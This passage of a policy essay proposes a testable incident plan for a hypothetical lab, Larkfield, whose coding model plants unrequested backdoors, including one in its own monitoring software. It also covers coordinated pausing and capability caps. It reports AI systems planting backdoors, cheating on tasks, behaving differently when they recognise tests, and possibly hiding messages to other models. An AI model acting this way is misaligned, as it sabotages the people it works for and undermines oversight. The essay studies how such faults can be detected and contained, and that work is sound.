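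Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO*. Amodei had already answered similar charges from Calvin after the bill leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, presents his reply as a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. The post accepts that these were large sacrifices, but argues that other considerations forced several of them.

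The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Perhaps the price would have been higher without the statement, but there is no sign that investors reacted to it the way the stock market once reacted to the first pollution figures.

The campaign against the draft bill achieved more with less. The bill's critics named particular clauses, and within three days of the leak Anthropic promised to rewrite one of them. The statement's signatories urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" but didn't say what Anthropic could do to satisfy them. They might have struggled to agree on a demand, since some want the opposite of what others want. If campaigners learned what Larkfield had done, they would do better to ask it to take the model away from its engineers by Friday than to call it an unsafe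 company.

Campaigners also need money. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the only funder of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages those organisations from criticising the company. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so the share sale could make the people best able to criticise the company more dependent on its founders' money.

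## What would a plan that outsiders could hold a lab to look like?

Anyone who wants Larkfield to take a model away from its engineers by Friday has a stronger case if the company has already promised to do so. Suppose that after the incident with the eleven backdoors, Larkfield retires the faulty model and writes a new plan that covers only one danger, models that plant backdoors nobody requested. All numbers in the plan and in the example that follows are imaginary.

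### Nine clauses, each written two ways

| Clause | Vague wording | Testable wording | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Evidence of concerning behaviour" | A test can't rule out that the model plants backdoors in 1 per cent of jobs, or anyone finds one in real code | The published result against the limit |
| Standard of evidence | "A robust assessment" | At least 500 new jobs and a 95 per cent interval; a suspicious change counts unless two reviewers find an innocent cause | The arithmetic and, through an auditor, the reviewers' notes |
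| Default action | "Appropriate measures" | Everyone loses access except a team of up to ten who study the fault | Access logs, through an auditor |
| Decision-maker | "Leadership" | The chief executive, or the chief scientist if she can't be reached within two hours | Who signed the decision |
| Independent challenger | "We value outside input" | An outside reviewer can extend a suspension once, by 14 days, and the board can't dismiss the reviewer meanwhile | The contract, and the reviewer's own public statement |
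| Time limit | "Promptly" | Access ends within 24 hours of the first written report | The time of the report and the time in the log |
| Who hears, in order | "Relevant stakeholders" | People running affected software within 24 hours of its discovery; officials within 48 hours of the first report; the public within 72 | The dates on the notices |
| Resuming | "Once we are satisfied" | A fresh test of 2,000 jobs rules out a rate of 0.5 per cent, and people have checked all the code the model wrote | The new result and, through an auditor, the review records |
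| Departures | "We may adapt our approach" | Any departure goes on a public web page within seven days, with the reasons and the job title of whoever approved it | Whether the page lists every departure that later comes to light |

The default action matters most, because it happens unless somebody takes responsibility for stopping it. Under the vague wording, the engineers keep the model until a busy chief executive decides otherwise. Larkfield can also make the default easier to carry out. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett repeated earlier advice that labs should plan which other projects could use the idle computers during a pause, and avoid promising release dates. A company that has promised customers a March release will find it much harder to stop in February.

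The challenger can prolong a suspension but can't order a release. The rule is deliberately one-sided because a mistake by the challenger would do less harm than one by the chief executive. Larkfield would lose the use of one model for two weeks, and its engineers would go back to the old one. A mistake by the chief executive could let a backdoor into the software that trains the next model. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, gives its advisory group no power to delay a decision.

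The limit for resuming is half the limit that triggers a suspension. With a single limit, a model close to it could go in and out of use every time Larkfield repeated the test. The new test must also use jobs the model has never seen.

Nobody can show that 1 per cent is the correct trigger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone measures a risk, but also finds that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus. Larkfield still has to pick a figure, and should do so before a launch date gives it a reason to prefer 2 per cent.

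### Three backdoors in 500 jobs

Larkfield's next model plants a backdoor in 3 of 500 test jobs, or 0.6 per cent. Another 500 jobs might have produced one backdoor or six, so the true rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.7 per cent. If the true rate were 1.7 per cent, a test this size would find three or fewer backdoors only about one time in forty, and higher rates would make that result even less likely.

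The limit of 1 per cent lies inside that interval, so the outcome depends on how the trigger is worded. If the plan requires a suspension when the rate is "shown to exceed 1 per cent", the engineers keep access to the model, because nobody has shown that. If it requires one when "1 per cent cannot be ruled out", they lose access. OpenAI used the second kind of standard when it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

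| Backdoors found | 95 per cent interval | "Shown to exceed 1 per cent" | "1 per cent cannot be ruled out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 500 | 0 to 0.7 per cent | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1 in 500 | 0.0 to 1.1 per cent | Carry on | Suspend |
| 3 in 500 | 0.1 to 1.7 per cent | Carry on | Suspend |
| 11 in 1,000 (the old model) | 0.6 to 2.0 per cent | Carry on | Suspend |
| 11 in 500 | 1.1 to 3.9 per cent | Suspend | Suspend |

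Even the eleven backdoors that began the affair would not have met the first wording. A model that planted backdoors at twice the limit would fail to meet it in more than half of 500-job tests. The first wording also gives a lab a reason to test less, since a small test rarely shows anything. A lab that wants to keep its model under the second wording has to run enough jobs to rule the danger out.

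Finding no backdoors in 500 jobs can't distinguish a harmless model from one that plants a backdoor once in every 1,000 jobs, because the second model would get through 500 jobs without planting any about three times in five. Over a million jobs, that model would leave about 1,000 backdoors, and a model with a rate of 0.6 per cent would leave about 6,000.

Gray Swan, a company that measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, makes a similar point about dishonesty in general. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. The best model it tested cheated 0.8 per cent of the time.

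Larkfield can't get to "very close to zero" by testing alone. To rule out a rate of one backdoor in 100,000 jobs, it would need about 370,000 jobs with no backdoors. Larkfield should have people review changes to the software that trains and monitors its models, however good the test results look.

The interval also assumes that the reviewers catch every backdoor. Larkfield could check this by having staff hide 20 backdoors in finished jobs without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 12, they probably miss about two in five, and the three they found in the test suggest there were about five in all. This correction would raise the estimate to 1 per cent.

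The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that misbehaviour may look rarer or more common than it is if the model recognises the test. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, to the researchers' surprise. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. So Larkfield can be more confident using its test to compare two models than to predict how many backdoors its engineers will get.

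### The first 72 hours

Forty engineers have been trying out the new model for a week, on about 200 jobs. A stricter plan would have made them wait for the test. At the rate found in the test, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of those jobs contains a backdoor.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | A reviewer reports hidden code in three of the 500 test jobs, and the 24 hours begin |
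| 10 a.m. | Staff copy the logs, the test records and the exact version of the model to storage that the project team can't alter |
| 11 a.m. | The chief executive and the challenger receive the same two-page note |
| 4 p.m. | Two reviewers fail to find an innocent cause, and the forty engineers lose access |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Twelve people start checking the 200 real jobs by hand |
| 3 p.m. | They find a fourth backdoor, in a tool that sorts alerts from Larkfield's monitoring system |
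| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Officials have a written report covering all four |
| 11 a.m. | The chief executive asks to restore access for a team with a launch on Friday; the challenger objects |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Larkfield publishes a one-page notice |

Staff save the records before anyone debates what they mean, because a team with a launch on Friday is likely to settle quickly on an explanation that allows the launch. Monday morning's note lists what the reviewers saw separately from what they suspect. They saw three programs that accept a password nobody requested. Their possible explanations are that the model copied an example from its training data, reacted to something artificial in the test, or hid the code to use later. The note also includes any disagreements among the reviewers.

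Nothing from the 200 jobs has reached customers, so Larkfield has no hospitals to warn. But the fourth backdoor was in Larkfield's own monitoring software, so New York and Illinois would probably expect a report by Friday afternoon. Under the plan, they receive it on Wednesday.

The plan is meant for situations like the chief executive's request on Wednesday. She has not met the conditions for resuming, so to restore access she would have to publish a departure from the plan under her own title, with the challenger's objection on record. She may decide that the launch is worth it, but she will more likely tell the team to use the old model.

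Thursday's notice gives the test result, when access ended, the discovery of a fourth backdoor in real code, who is investigating, and the date of the next update. Only officials and the auditor receive the details that could help an attacker. The notice should also state that nobody yet knows why the model does this. Three days is enough time to stop using a model and tell people, but finding the cause could take months.

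### Fixing a secret annex in advance

Larkfield can't publish its 500 test jobs or reveal how its monitors work, so it puts this information in a confidential annex. Outsiders might then suspect the company of rewriting the annex after a bad result. Larkfield can address this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the annex in advance.

1. Larkfield finishes the annex and adds a long string of random characters to defeat guessing.
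2. It runs the file through a standard method such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits.
3. It publishes those 64 characters somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register.
4. A year later it gives the file, with the random characters, to an auditor.
5. The auditor runs the same method. If the result matches the published code, the file is the one Larkfield had a year ago.

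This works because even the smallest change produces a completely different code. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which they found weaknesses in December, so a cautious company might publish two codes calculated by unrelated methods, which would force a forger to defeat both.

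A matching code proves only that the file is unchanged. The annex could still be full of easy jobs, and Larkfield could have run a different test or let the people who train the model see the annex. It could also publish the codes of ten different annexes and later show the auditor whichever suits it best. The plan should therefore allow only one current annex at a time, with a public number and date, and treat a refusal to open it as a departure from the plan. Correcting a typing error will change the code, so Larkfield should then publish the new code with a line of explanation and keep the old file.

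The same method could help with other secrets. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the November date and will not see the work begin. The post does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training schedule in the summer, it could now show an auditor the original date. A company could commit to a schedule it never meant to keep, so the auditor would also want to check whether staff had been working to it.

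### Ways the plan could fail

Larkfield could choose a trigger that never fires. With a limit of 5 per cent, every model in the table above would pass. Readers may not know whether 5 per cent is lenient, but they can understand a list of Larkfield's last six models showing which ones the trigger would have caught. If it would have caught none of them, not even the one that caused the scandal, Larkfield should explain why it chose that trigger.

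Larkfield could also repeat the test until the model passes. A model that plants a backdoor once in 500 jobs has about a 37 per cent chance of a clean result. If Larkfield ran five separate tests and reported only the best, it would have a clean result nine times in ten. A hash wouldn't reveal this, because the annex would be the same each time. An auditor would have to compare the reported tests with the computing records, and an outside evaluator could write some of the jobs after the model was finished.

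The stricter trigger will cause more false alarms. With 500 jobs, a single backdoor is enough to suspend a model, so a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would be suspended nearly two times in five. If false alarms happen every month, reviewers will feel pressure to classify backdoors as ordinary bugs. Larkfield can reduce the problem by testing more, since a model with that rate would almost never be suspended in a test of 2,000 jobs. It can also limit the disruption in the early hours of a response, so that a mistaken report means forty engineers lose a new tool for three days. Reviewers should not be penalised for mistaken reports.

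Some emergencies won't fit any trigger. For example, a model might start hiding messages to other models in its code, which a trigger for backdoors wouldn't cover. Larkfield could let the head of safety or the challenger suspend any model for 72 hours for a reason not on the list, provided they write the reason down. Following the plan could also be dangerous. If the system that watches for intruders relies on the model, cutting it off within a day could leave the network unguarded. The chief executive should then break the time limit and explain why on the public page. Each departure from the plan should expire after two weeks so that an exception made in an emergency doesn't become permanent.

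Outsiders can also count the departures listed on the page. One departure in two years suggests that the company either takes the plan seriously or doesn't record its departures, and the auditor can find out which. Ten in the same period would suggest that the plan needs rewriting.

### Pausing together

If one lab pauses alone, a rival that keeps its own faulty model running may get to market first, so Alaga and Schuett propose that labs pause together. In their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts those already on sale, and stops publishing related research. Other labs hear about the failure and do the same. The first lab isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds protections, and all the labs resume when the results meet an agreed standard.

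"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a plan in which labs pause some of their work when any lab's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The versions rely on public pressure, an agreement among labs, a shared auditor, or the law. A shared auditor could notify every lab it works with as soon as one model fails, so the labs wouldn't have to negotiate with each other, which might avoid some problems with competition law.

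In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But Alaga and Schuett don't define that threshold or say which models count as similar to the one that crossed it. A rival's model may or may not share a backdoor, depending on how the rival trained it. It would be more reasonable to require each rival to run a comparable test within a week and to pause if the result meets the rival's own threshold. That is also easier to check than whether two models are similar.

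Labs that agree to slow down together take a legal risk. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The subscribers argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that the labs needn't wait for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

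The subscribers accept that AI should slow down for safety, but complain that the labs' approach "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". This is a fair worry about a private understanding between labs to slow down, because no single lab would have to justify its pace. It applies much less to a public plan that binds only Larkfield. If Larkfield suspends its own model under its own rule and tells rivals what it found, it has not agreed with them on anything about products or prices.

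The usual argument against any pause is that foreign rivals would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. When American labs hold models back, Chinese labs have fewer new ones to learn from, so the lead may shrink less than people expect. That is some reassurance for a country, but little help to Larkfield if it pauses alone and loses a customer to a domestic competitor. However, the plan requires Larkfield only to suspend one faulty model for some weeks, not to halt research, and a bank choosing a supplier might count the suspension in Larkfield's favour.

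### A shared limit on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits would apply before any model misbehaves. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

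One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the same measurement on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better on both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure and published the company's own figures, even though they help competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such yardstick. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than counting computing power, since labs keep getting more out of the same number of chips.

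OpenAI presents its proposal as a starting point, and by the standard of Larkfield's nine clauses it is only that. It specifies a measure but no number. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal also leaves open who would check the labs and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

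Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scores only 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

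Loss is also easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a lab could, with almost no effort, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. This would be easier than most cheating on tests, where the cheater has to look better than they are.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks in reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents.

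How much these objections matter depends on how far models can improve without better pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best of those models (interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that the leading labs are similar, but if they are, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. That would still be a large effect for a limit on one number, provided labs reported perplexity honestly.

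Kaplan would track several things, including the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. A lab could game some of these too, for instance by measuring a model before its last round of training, so an outside evaluator should choose when to measure. No cap on general ability would have protected Larkfield, because a fairly ordinary coding model can plant a backdoor.

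Amodei's proposed law also includes capability thresholds, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for them. He does specify that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. But a waiting period is at least easy for outsiders to check by counting days, as long as they know when it began and somebody other than the lab decides what counts as safety work.
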